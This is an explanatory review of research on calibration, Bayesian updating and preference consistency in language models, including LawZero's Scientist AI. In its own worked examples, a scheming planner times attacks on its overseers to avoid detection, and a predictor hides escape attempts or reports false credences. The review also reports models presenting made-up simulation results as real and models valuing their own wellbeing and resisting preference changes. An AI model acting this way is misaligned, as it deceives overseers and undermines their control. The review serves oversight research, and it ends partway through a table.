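van Steenkiste and Linzen suggest that language models can internalise the core principles of Bayesian inference. A model could also match the Bayesian assistant's recommendations without having anything like its beliefs. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, looked for evidence inside the trained models, mainly Gemma. (Qiu and Linzen are among the authors, so this isn't an independent check.)

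Gemma's recommendations matched the Bayesian assistant's 84 per cent of the time after Bayesian teaching and 69 per cent after oracle teaching. When the Bayesian-taught model disagreed with the assistant, it tended to prefer the assistant's second choice, while the oracle-taught model's errors were more evenly spread. Reordering the evidence made no significant difference to either model, which is correct because the order of a customer's choices carries no information in this task.

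The researchers then probed both models for beliefs about the customer's tastes. The beliefs they recovered were close to the assistant's, and closer in the Bayesian-taught model. To test whether the models used these beliefs, the researchers altered the activations to resemble those for a customer who, say, strongly prefers low prices. The Bayesian-taught model's recommendations then changed or stayed the same as they should have with a balanced accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.52, about chance, for the oracle-taught model. Herrmann and Levinstein call this kind of evidence "use", and the coherence probes in the previous section lacked it.

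In a further experiment, an ordinary program chose the best flight using the beliefs that the probes had read. For the Bayesian-taught model, this raised agreement with the assistant only from 84 to 86 per cent, so the model was already making nearly full use of its beliefs. For the oracle-taught model, agreement rose from 69 to 78 per cent, which shows that the model encoded information about the customer that it didn't use when choosing flights. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that Bayesian teaching makes a model as Bayesian as its beliefs allow, and that its remaining disagreement with the assistant comes mostly from errors in those beliefs.

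### Better reports without equally better decisions

The oracle-taught model raises a problem for relying on stated credences, since the credence a model reports can differ from what guides its actions. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured this difference using problems with a known correct posterior. A model might see 300 past cases, estimate the probability that a new case is positive, and, in a separate conversation, decide whether to label it positive when false positives and false negatives carry different penalties. The loss from a bad decision can then be divided into the loss the model would incur if it acted perfectly on its reported credence and the loss from acting differently.

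Sun and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3-8B on three tasks: tables of past cases, hail forecasts and clinical notes. One version earned a reward for accurate credences only,

reward = 1 − (reported credence − correct posterior)²,

and another earned a reward for good decisions only. The first gave much better credences, but when the researchers asked for decisions in separate conversations, the decisions improved far less. The second made better decisions while its reported credences improved only slightly. It may have learned a shortcut from evidence to action that never passes through the credence it reports. Training on both together improved both.

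This bears on the idea, introduced at the start of this reference, that calibrated reports help overseers while calibrated private estimates help a schemer. If training can improve a model's reports much more than its decisions, developers might be able to give overseers calibrated reports without greatly improving the private estimates a schemer would use. The experiment only weakly supports this, because the model's decisions also improved somewhat and it had no goals of its own to pursue. The experiment also suggests a danger, which is that a model could report excellent credences while basing its decisions on something else.

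The gap narrows when a model's stated credence stays in the conversation. In that case, the version trained only on credences also made better decisions. Overseers could therefore require an AI to state its credences before it acts, though this helps only if the AI then uses them.

### Models that reason at length and run code

The models in most of these experiments were small or answered without much reasoning. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested newer models that could reason at length and run programs. One of its two tasks is the game of twenty questions about an animal, which is used to compare a model's credences with those that follow from its own likelihoods. In the other, ProteinWorld, a model has to identify which of eight types an invented protein belongs to, using the results of up to six experiments. The prompt states every probability needed to apply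 Bayes' rule.

Without extended reasoning, all the models updated badly on both tasks. The probability they finally gave the right answer was at least 30 percentage points lower than that of an exact Bayesian that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, newer models came very close to the exact posteriors on the simple version of ProteinWorld. The best of them, Gemma 4 31B, made only arithmetic mistakes on the protein problems and stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions about animals.

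In a harder version, no formula gives the likelihoods, and the sensible method is to simulate many cases on a computer. The models recognised this, but when they couldn't run code, some of them made up results and reported them as though they had run a simulation. An overseer who saw only those results might have taken them for careful work. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and did about as well as the exact Bayesian.

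These results weaken any claim that language models can't follow Bayes' rule, but they don't support treating updating as a separate quality. The improvement came from extended reasoning and code, which also make models better at mathematics, programming and hacking. The outlook on the relative-progress test is mixed at best. Filbry and colleagues expect good updating to speed up scientific discovery, and AI research, with its many quick experiments, is an obvious place to use it. The ProteinWorld prompt also supplied the likelihoods, which are the hardest part of the problem. A researcher who wants to know whether an AI's odd behaviour is a sign of scheming isn't given likelihoods and can't get them from code.

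### Which evidence, which wording and which prior

Sun and colleagues list four reasons a reported credence can differ from the correct posterior: the model has a different prior, it fails to extract everything relevant from the evidence, its update breaks Bayes' rule, or the procedure measures its credence badly. Only breaking Bayes' rule is a fault in updating, and the answer alone may not show which problem occurred.

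Judging an update also requires knowing how the model interpreted the evidence. Suppose an engineer shows a model ten failed safety tests and its credence that the system is unsafe hardly moves. The model has badly under-updated if those were the only tests she ran, but it may be right if it suspects that she picked the ten worst results out of a thousand. A researcher scoring the update has to decide which of these the prompt implied, and the model may have read the prompt differently.

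Sun and colleagues ran into this problem in their own benchmark. They generated outcomes that depended only on how many features a case had, but they didn't state this in the prompt. The models' losses fell when the answers were rescored under a rule that depends on which features a case has, so some of the apparent errors in inference were probably reasonable inferences from a different assumption.

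Wording also affects how far a model moves. Farmer, Kochar and Lee (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models*, asked models for probabilities before and after they saw outside evidence, such as scores from a program that checks answers. Across 4,975 problems, a simple formula explained about three quarters of the variation. For a choice between two answers, it amounts to

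new log odds = α × (old log odds + log of the evidence ratio).

With α = 1 this is Bayes' rule, provided the scores are real likelihoods, which nobody has shown. With α = 0.5, the engineer who should go from 0.3 to 0.63 reaches only 0.57. Even a test result that favours neither side would take her from 0.3 to 0.40, because α weakens the influence of her prior as well as that of the evidence. The value of α changed with the prompt, the form of the evidence and the method of extracting the probabilities, and it was often lower in later rounds of revision. Farmer and colleagues therefore treat α as a description of a particular set-up. On their evidence, a claim that a model "under-updates" is incomplete without the prompt.

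Even a perfect updater can mislead people if it starts from bad assumptions. When Qiu and colleagues replaced the simulated customers with 500 people, the Bayesian assistant did worse than the language models it had taught. The assistant assumed that customers always choose according to their tastes, but people are sometimes careless or inconsistent. If a reasoner thinks someone with certain tastes could never make a particular choice, one careless click will lead it to give those tastes a credence of 0, and Bayes' rule can never raise a credence from 0. The untrained models assumed that customers like low prices, which was usually true, so they did surprisingly well with people from the first round, although they learned nothing afterwards.

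Answers to safety questions depend heavily on priors because decisive evidence is rare. Suppose two AI advisers see a result that is ten times as likely if a new system is scheming as if it is not. One raises its probability of scheming from 0.01 to 0.09, and the other from 0.5 to 0.91. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly and would get full marks on the BCC test. Enough further evidence would bring their estimates together, but a company that has to decide this month whether to deploy the system must choose which prior to trust.

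## Calibration as a training target and as a basis for safe design

A company choosing between two advisers with different priors would learn a lot from how well calibrated their past forecasts were. Developers can train a model to be well calibrated, but the usual way of grading answers trains it to sound more certain than it should.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the computer scientist Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that such guesses persist because of how people grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10 per cent chance of being right, it scores 0.1 points on average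 by guessing and 0 by admitting that it doesn't know, so guessing is always the better strategy. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both know 60 of the answers and have a one in four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If one model admits when it doesn't know, it scores 60, while the other, by guessing, will on average score 70 and make 30 false statements.

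Kalai and colleagues would fix this by stating a confidence threshold t in each question and charging for mistakes. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs

t / (1 − t) points.

At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) The expected score from answering is then 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points at 80 per cent confidence and 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 at 70 per cent. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when confidence is above 75 per cent. On the imaginary test, the cautious model still scores 60, but the model that guesses falls to 70 − 90 = −20.

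Some school examinations already deduct points for wrong answers. If the instructions state the confidence threshold for answering, a tester can ask the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the model becomes more selective by the right amount. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. The model doesn't have to state a probability, because its choice to answer or decline shows whether its confidence is above the threshold.

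"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that the main benchmarks penalise wrong answers more than admissions of uncertainty, rather than leaving this to a separate test for false statements. While most leaderboards reward guessing, a developer whose model admits uncertainty will lose places on them. Changing the scores wouldn't prevent every error. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in a model's training text appear only once, then by the paper's estimate a model trained only to predict text would get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

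### Rewarding honest confidence

A developer could also have the model state its confidence and score it on every threshold at once. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that this leads to a familiar scoring rule. To see why, multiply all the points by 1 − t, so that the penalties can't grow without limit. A right answer now earns 1 − t and a wrong one costs t. If the model states a confidence of q and answers whenever q is above the threshold, its average over all thresholds is q − q²/2 for a right answer and −q²/2 for a wrong one. Doubling both gives

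1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right

−q² if it is wrong.

One reward for training calibration gives a model one point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier score of its stated confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses this reward in reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, and training makes the kinds that earn the most reward more likely.

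The reward might seem to set honesty against accuracy, but it doesn't. If the answer has a true chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero when the model reports q = p and lowers the reward otherwise, so honest reporting is best. The expected reward is then p², which is higher for answers that are more likely to be right. For example, an answer with a 0.8 chance of being right earns 0.64 on average, and one with a 0.5 chance earns 0.25.

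The reward must include the point for being right, because with only the Brier score a model could get a perfect result by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence of 0. If the developer keeps the point but uses the logarithmic score instead, a model that gives an answer with a 0.5 chance of being right, and honestly reports that confidence, scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. It would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which scores 0. The Brier score avoids this problem because its penalty can never exceed 1.

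Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They measured calibration by expected calibration error, which sorts answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, giving larger groups more weight. A perfect score is 0.

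| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on six other benchmarks | Calibration error on six other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, with a second model trained to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Calibration reward (RLCR) | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

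RLCR's calibration reward barely reduced accuracy on HotpotQA and nearly eliminated the calibration error. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the right-or-wrong reward made calibration worse than it was before training, while RLCR halved the error. But an error of 0.21 is still large, since a user who relies on the model's stated confidence will misjudge its accuracy by 21 percentage points on average.

Training on mathematics gave similar results. Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, RLCR reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 while accuracy stayed at about 73 per cent. On benchmarks outside mathematics, the error fell from 0.49 to 0.25 and accuracy dropped slightly, from 52.5 to 50.9 per cent. Another version, first trained on 500 examples of how to analyse its own uncertainty, had the best calibration, but its accuracy outside mathematics fell to 43.8 per cent.

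A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones, so Damani and colleagues also measured how often a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. On HotpotQA, this happened 50 per cent of the time with the right-or-wrong reward, which is no better than chance, and 69 per cent of the time with RLCR.

Most of the improvement came from the reward itself. Telling the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence only reduced its error from 0.37 to 0.34. Even without that analysis, the RLCR model's error was only 0.09.

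Calibration training also improved consistency. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's confidences in rival answers summed to about 1, as they should. On other benchmarks the sums were too high, but closer to 1 than the conventionally trained model's. This is an exception to the general lesson that improving one reasoning quality doesn't improve the others.

These results support separability from general capability, at least for one small model and a few benchmarks, though Damani and colleagues didn't measure deception. The relative-progress test is less favourable, because they also found that sampling several answers and weighting each vote by its stated confidence made the final answers more accurate, which any AI company would want for its products. Other researchers are already building on the method. *RL-ARC* (2026) trains models with the same combination of correctness and Brier score, and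 also uses confidence stated during reasoning.

### How well reasoning models know their own errors

Most experiments on calibration training use small models. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four large commercial or open reasoning models without extra training: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. Each model gave answers to questions from five benchmarks, with a confidence from 0 to 100 for each answer. The models often gave confidences above 85 per cent even when they were wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best calibrated overall.

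All four models looked well calibrated on easy benchmarks, mostly because they were usually right. A model that always states 95 per cent confidence is overconfident by only 2 points where it is right 93 per cent of the time, but by 60 points where it is right 35 per cent of the time. Gemini's calibration error followed this pattern almost exactly across the benchmarks. A more capable model can therefore look better calibrated without being any better at recognising its mistakes. SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions on which every model scored below 40 per cent, is a much better test.

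Longer reasoning improved calibration only when it led to more right answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, raising reasoning effort from low to high increased accuracy by 10.8 per cent and reduced calibration error by 5.5 per cent. On SimpleQA, accuracy barely improved and calibration error grew. On questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort, calibration error rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Longer reasoning seems to have made the models more confident in their wrong answers, much like the belief entrenchment in the Martingale Score experiments.

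Reviewing a model's written reasoning can improve its calibration. Mei and colleagues gave the reasoning to a model in a fresh session and asked how likely the answer was to be right. One model had dated a sculpture to 1961 with 75 per cent confidence, but the correct year was 1969. In the fresh session, the model identified the reasoning as only a guess from the sculptor's age and reduced the confidence to 20 per cent. Asking the model to look for flaws worked better than asking a neutral question, which slightly increased the average error. The method improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude.

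Companies released all four models between December 2024 and February 2025, so these figures shouldn't be applied to today's much stronger models. The incentive to guess may remain, though. Mei and colleagues note that GPT-4, before OpenAI trained it on human feedback, had a lower calibration error on part of one benchmark than any of their four models. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI used the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to words, while Mei and colleagues asked their models for a number. But it fits the argument in Redwood Research's project description that ordinary training can damage useful skills and leave room for others to improve them.

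### A predictor without goals

Calibration training can make a model's stated confidence more reliable, but it doesn't stop the model from having goals. Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer and founder of the nonprofit LawZero, wants to build a system that predicts well and has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduces this system as Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use them to answer questions. People could use it for research, including safety research, or to check the actions of other AIs.

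In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, goals and affordances (the ways a system can act on the world). LawZero wants to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

The most detailed safety argument comes from Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They think usual training accidentally gives language models goals in two ways. A model that imitates human text may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and a model rewarded for pleasing people may learn to steer them instead of informing them.

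To prevent the first problem, Scientist AI would learn from data that separates what someone said from what is true. For example, its data would record that the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth is flat, rather than present the claim as fact. The predictor then has to give a credence to the claim itself, as one possible explanation of why someone made it. A user can ask for that credence rather than for what people would say about the Earth's shape.

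To prevent the second, developers would never reward the predictor for what its predictions cause. A weather service that keeps whichever forecasters sell the most umbrellas will end up with forecasters who predict too much rain, even if none of them means to deceive anyone. Judging forecasters only against a fixed archive of past weather avoids this bias. Bengio and colleagues call training of this kind consequence-invariant. The predictor may still predict what its own answers would cause, but those consequences can't influence its training.

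Training aims to bring the predictor's credences as close as possible to those that Bayes' rule gives for a broad prior and a fixed set of data. According to *Latent Coherence*, training also penalises inconsistent credences, and only the correct posterior gets the best possible score. The design therefore depends on consistency, updating and calibration. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor "honest" if its answers don't depend on their consequences. An honest predictor can still be wrong because it has too little data or computing power, or a bad prior.

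Before anyone sees an answer, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how likely the answer is to cause a specified harm, and compares this with the likelihood if no answer is given. Suppose the probability of harm is 0.1 per cent if the system gives no answer and 0.5 per cent if it answers. Answering then makes the odds of harm about five times higher, which raises their natural logarithm by 1.6. If the limit on this increase is 1, the system withholds the answer. The guardrail depends on good calibration at very low probabilities, because a predictor that wrongly put the second probability at 0.1 per cent would let the answer through.

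### Why a dangerous predictor should be rare

The main safety theorem concerns harms that require many wrong safety judgements, such as harm from a long plan that the guardrail would have to approve at every step. Bengio and colleagues argue that only a tiny share of possible predictors would make all the necessary mistakes, because the mistakes have to fit together. Training that does not reward a predictor for the consequences of its predictions does not directly favour these dangerous predictors.

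They write this as

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with roughly the same training score, before any training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured either quantity for a real system.

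The theorem is reassuring only if C and R are both small, and both assumptions are open to doubt. The mistakes needed for a disaster may not be independent. A predictor with one false belief, such as that a certain chemical is harmless, would wrongly approve every step of a plan that uses it. Because this takes one error rather than hundreds, such predictors could be much more common than they would be if the errors were independent. Bengio and colleagues exclude mistakes caused by too little data or computing power from their guarantee, which makes the theorem easier to defend but leaves out a serious danger.

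Keeping C small could also be difficult in practice. Besides the right training program, the guarantee requires that developers not choose between versions of the predictor by how well they do after release. But a company would be strongly tempted to keep the versions that customers like, which would bring back a reward for consequences.

### Objections to the design

Calibration is measured as an average, so a predictor can score well despite a few disastrous errors. For example, a predictor might give a 1 per cent chance of harm to each of 1,000 proposed actions. For 990 of them this is its real estimate, and about ten of those turn out to be harmful, as expected. The other ten are attempts to escape control, which it rates at 1 per cent even though it has calculated that they will succeed. About 20 actions then cause harm, or 2 per cent instead of 1, and a gap of one percentage point is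 too small to stand out on most calibration charts. Mei and colleagues also report the largest gap in any confidence group, but that measure would miss the problem here too, because the ten false estimates are grouped with hundreds of real ones.

Bengio and colleagues accept that good average calibration isn't enough. They argue that with enough computing power, the predictor will almost never be confident about something when the correct posterior isn't. This addresses confident falsehoods more directly than a calibration score does, but the claim is about the long run and covers only agreement with the posterior. If the data don't reveal a danger, the correct posterior will miss it too. Even rare errors may be too frequent when a single answer could cause harm. The natural response is to use wide safety margins and withhold many answers, which makes the system less useful.

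Other critics doubt that a powerful predictor would stay free of goals. A comment on the LessWrong post of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a strong enough system will probably form hypotheses about itself, and that something equivalent to lasting goals could then arise wherever its model of the world is wrong. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* similarly predicts that a successful Scientist AI would have the same alignment failures as an agent. Bengio and colleagues reply that the predictor supports its answers with explanations in ordinary language, and that training penalises an explanation whose credences don't support its conclusion. They argue that a hidden goal would therefore either appear in the explanations or cause repeated errors in the same direction, which would worsen the predictor's training score.

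The reply works against a goal that the predictor can put into words, but Bengio and colleagues admit that some of the predictor's internal representations may have no equivalent in language. In his talk on this problem, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio says that such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. Withholding knowledge is acceptable in a guardrail only if the system treats the missing answer as a reason to stop.

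Predictions can also change what they predict. If a trusted AI says that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail. If it says the bank is safe, the bank survives. Both forecasts are accurate once published, so the AI can't choose between them on accuracy alone. The predictor in the LawZero design treats publication as an action and works out what would happen if each forecast were published. A separate program then chooses between them by rules that people can inspect. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that this moves the choice out of the predictor but doesn't remove it. Someone still has to write the rule that determines whether the bank survives, and writing it requires values as well as good credences.

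A more practical objection is that people want agents. If someone repeatedly asks a predictor which action is most likely to make money, and a program carries out each answer, the two together are an agent. Bengio and colleagues' theorem does not cover the safety of such agents. Bengio told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that his earlier presentations had focused too much on predictors without goals. In the short term, he would use a predictor to improve the monitors that companies already place around agents they don't trust. He also believes that developers can turn the predictor into a capable agent while keeping its safety guarantees.

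Using the predictor as a monitor is the more convincing plan because a company could adopt it without giving up its own agents, but the predictor still has to be good enough to judge them. Its full design wouldn't start from an existing language model, and it requires a new way of labelling training data. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for this labelling but no finished program. Critics therefore worry that the predictor will arrive after companies have built much more dangerous systems. Even if it arrives in time, people could use it to do harm. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that a safe method could still be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons", which is one reason LawZero has an outside board.

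### Calibrated beliefs and calibrated reports

Whether calibration passes the asymmetry test depends on who has access to the credences. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and its overseers have time to check 100. If they can't use its confidence to choose which answers to check, they will find about ten errors. Suppose instead that the AI is calibrated and honestly reports a confidence of 0.6 for 200 answers and 0.975 for the other 800. About 80 of the errors are then in the first group, so checking 100 answers from that group will find about 40 errors, four times as many.

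A misaligned planner can also use calibrated credences, without sharing them. For example, a planner might attack only if it thinks its chance of being caught is below 10 per cent, when the real chance is 2 per cent for a fifth of its opportunities and 40 per cent for the rest. If it is overconfident and puts the chance at 5 per cent every time, it attacks at the first opportunity, and its overseers catch it about 32 per cent of the time. If it can tell the opportunities apart, it waits for a low-risk one, and they catch it only 2 per cent of the time.

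A third planner is calibrated but can't tell the opportunities apart. It estimates a 32 per cent chance of being caught each time, so it never attacks. Better calibration alone can therefore deter a scheming AI, but the ability to tell good opportunities from bad ones makes it dangerous. This matters for training methods such as RLCR, which improved both calibration and this ability. The deterrence also lasts only as long as the planner's real chances are poor.

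Sun and colleagues' experiments suggested that training can improve a model's reports more than its decisions. Damani and colleagues' experiments offer some evidence that a model's reports can also fail to reflect information it already has. On HotpotQA, the conventionally trained model's stated confidence couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones. The probabilities it gave to the words of its answers were more informative, since right answers scored higher than wrong ones 72 per cent of the time, slightly better than the 69 per cent for the RLCR model's stated confidence. Part of what RLCR taught may therefore have been how to report information the model already had. If so, the training gave overseers new information while adding little to what a scheming model would already have. The evidence is limited, because the word probabilities did less well on other benchmarks and were much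 too high on average even on HotpotQA.

The reports would still have to be honest when honesty matters most, such as when someone asks a model whether its own code is safe. RLCR rewards honest confidence on questions that developers can mark, but nobody will be able to mark that answer in time. A scheming model could therefore learn to be perfectly calibrated on the marked questions and still understate the danger of its code. Behavioural calibration is harder to fake for a model optimising for its score, because acting on anything but its real credences would lose it points. But a model that recognises a test can choose its answers strategically, just as it can choose what confidence to report.

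Scientist AI offers a different solution, in which overseers see the same credences that guide the agent's actions. The agent would have to ask the predictor about the results of its plans, and people could read both the questions and the answers. This works only if the agent can't form good estimates of its own. A capable language model in that role already has some, and it could consult the predictor to look compliant while using its own estimates to plan.

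## When consistency extends from beliefs to choices and goals

An AI that states one credence and acts on another can pass every consistency check on its stated credences. To detect the mismatch, overseers have to compare those credences with the AI's choices. Sun and colleagues could do this because they specified the penalty for each kind of mistake in their problems, but in most real decisions, nobody knows how an AI weighs one mistake against another.

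### Testing stated credences against choices

Suppose a medical AI says that a patient has a 20 per cent chance of heart disease, then diagnoses heart disease. This choice contradicts the stated probability if the AI considers a missed case and a false alarm equally bad, but it is sensible if the AI considers a missed case ten times worse. A single decision therefore can't show whether the AI acted on the probability it stated.

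In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) test this without guessing how the AI weighs its mistakes. They check whether any near-rational agent could hold the credences the AI states and make the choices it makes. Such an agent assigns each possible result a utility, a number for how much it values that result. It tends to pick the action with the highest expected utility, but may choose partly at random.

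For the first test, suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 0.2 probability of having heart disease, then diagnoses it in 50 of them and clears the other 50. The model has the same credence and the same utilities for every patient, whatever those utilities are, so a near-rational agent could divide the patients only by chance, and about as many should turn out to be ill in one group as in the other. If 15 of the diagnosed patients are ill but only 5 of the cleared ones, the model's choices used information that its stated credence left out. The test assumes that utilities depend only on the diagnosis and the patient's real condition. Otherwise, one could explain any pattern by saying that the model liked diagnosing those 50 people.

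The second test checks whether the model's choices change with its stated credences. As the stated chance of illness rises, a near-rational agent must shift towards actions that are more valuable if the patient is ill. The model fails if the researchers can find no set of utilities that makes its choices fit this rule. Yamin and colleagues prove that a model that passes both tests is indistinguishable, on those cases, from some near-rational agent that really holds the stated credences.

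The researchers ran the tests on GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The models saw 200 cases in each of four areas (heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying infants) and could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. All 16 combinations of model and area failed the first test. To measure how badly they failed, the researchers predicted each patient's real condition from the model's stated credence alone, then from its credence and decision together. Adding the decision reduced the prediction error by an average of 15 per cent for Llama, but only 5 or 6 per cent for the other three. On the second test, only Llama's decisions about fever clearly failed.

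The stronger models' small average gaps are encouraging, although some individual gaps were large, such as 22 per cent for DeepSeek on heart disease. Models that did well on these tests didn't necessarily obey the law of total probability, so agreement between credences and choices is a separate quality from probabilistic consistency.

A simple lie can pass both tests. Suppose a model always states half its real credence, so that it says 0.2 when it acts on 0.4. The stated credence still contains all the model's information and rises when the real one does. A near-rational agent with different utilities could therefore hold the stated credences and make the same choices. Checking the stated credences against real outcomes would expose this lie, but only on questions whose answers people eventually learn. Yamin and colleagues accept that a sophisticated deceiver could pass the tests.

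### Penalising inconsistent choices without an answer key

De Finetti's Dutch book result is a representation theorem, meaning it identifies exactly which behaviour some objective or set of credences could explain. Andrews (2026) argues in *Revealed Rationality* that researchers can turn such theorems into tests and training penalties for language models. Neither requires known correct answers, because the researcher generates artificial choices and checks only whether the model's responses are consistent with each other.

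One of them, Afriat's theorem, concerns spending. For example, an AI might buy lunch for an office. On Monday, apples cost £2 and rolls £1, and it buys three apples and one roll for £7. On Tuesday, apples cost £1 and rolls £2, and it buys one apple and three rolls, again for £7. On each day, the other day's basket would have cost only £5. Monday's choice suggests that the AI prefers Monday's basket, and Tuesday's choice suggests the opposite, so no fixed utility function that values more food over less could explain both. To measure the inconsistency, one shrinks both budgets in the comparison until the contradiction disappears, at 5/7 of their original size. The penalty is 1 − 5/7, or about 0.29.

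According to Andrews, an earlier study by Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 out of 1 on average, higher than people score in similar experiments. That study used only two goods and fairly few budgets, so the model had few chances to contradict itself.

A third theorem, by Echenique and Saito, provides a way to test credences and preferences together. Suppose an AI divides its money between tickets that pay £1 if it rains and tickets that pay £1 if it stays dry. When both cost the same, the AI buys more rain tickets, which suggests that it considers rain more likely. But when rain tickets cost half as much as dry ones, it buys more dry tickets. If each extra pound is worth no more to the AI than the last, this second choice makes sense only if it considers dry weather more than twice as likely as rain. Andrews did not know of anyone who had run this test on language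 models.

A model could reduce all these penalties to zero and still have terrible goals. For example, an AI that always buys as much computing power as it can will pass Afriat's test. Andrews therefore recommends the penalties only as a supplement to other training. The standard of rationality also needs careful choice, because overseers may want an AI to be extra cautious when probabilities are unknown, and ordinary expected utility leaves no room for that.

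These penalties bear differently on the asymmetry test. Consistent credences can make an AI's reports more useful to overseers. Consistent preferences make an aligned AI more predictable, but they also make a misaligned AI better at pursuing its goals.

### Preferences that became more consistent with scale

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reported that language models were already developing consistent preferences that nobody had chosen for them. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed a model two at a time, labelled A and B, and asked which it preferred. They usually repeated each question ten times and swapped the order of the options, because models sometimes favour one letter.

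They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. In their method, each event x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The chance that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ converts the gap into a probability using the normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. The better these utilities predict choices that the researchers held back, the more consistent the model's preferences are.

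The fit improved steadily with scale across 23 models. Circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, fell below 1 per cent of the sampled triples for the largest models. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average value of their possible results. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their own highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. This last result matters most for safety because it links the utilities to answers other than choices between two given options.

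Some of the preferences were disturbing. By the researchers' calculation, GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. It valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people. Larger models were also more averse to future changes to their strongest preferences, though Mazeika and colleagues stress that this doesn't show that any model actively resists such changes. More reassuringly, larger models were generally more opposed to gaining power by force.

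The exchange rates between lives need caution because they come from fitted curves. For each country, the utility of N lives is roughly a × ln(N) + b. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is

e^(difference in b / a).

A utility difference of 1 gives a rate of 2.7 if a is 1, but about 12 if a is 0.4. A model whose utilities depend only weakly on the number of lives can therefore appear to value one nationality many times more than another, even if its utilities for the two differ only slightly. The model would still be biased, but the rate would exaggerate the bias.

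### A harder test of the same preferences

A utility function can fit a fixed list of choices without predicting new ones. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this by making some of the events in Mazeika and colleagues' list better or worse. To take an invented example, a model that prefers a good new library to a repaired bridge should also prefer an excellent new library to the repaired bridge. The researchers wrote seven versions of each of 100 events, from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 other events, 20 times each. A consistent model should never choose an event less often as the event improves.

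When the models compared two versions of an event directly, they picked the better one 97 per cent of the time on average. But when they compared the versions with other events, only about 60 per cent of the sequences never fell. The table shows this share for the six models tested both with and without extended reasoning, and the share of sequences with a statistically clear upward trend.

| Model | Never fell: without → with reasoning | Clear upward trend: without → with reasoning |
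|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% → 58.2% | 86.1% → 76.8% |
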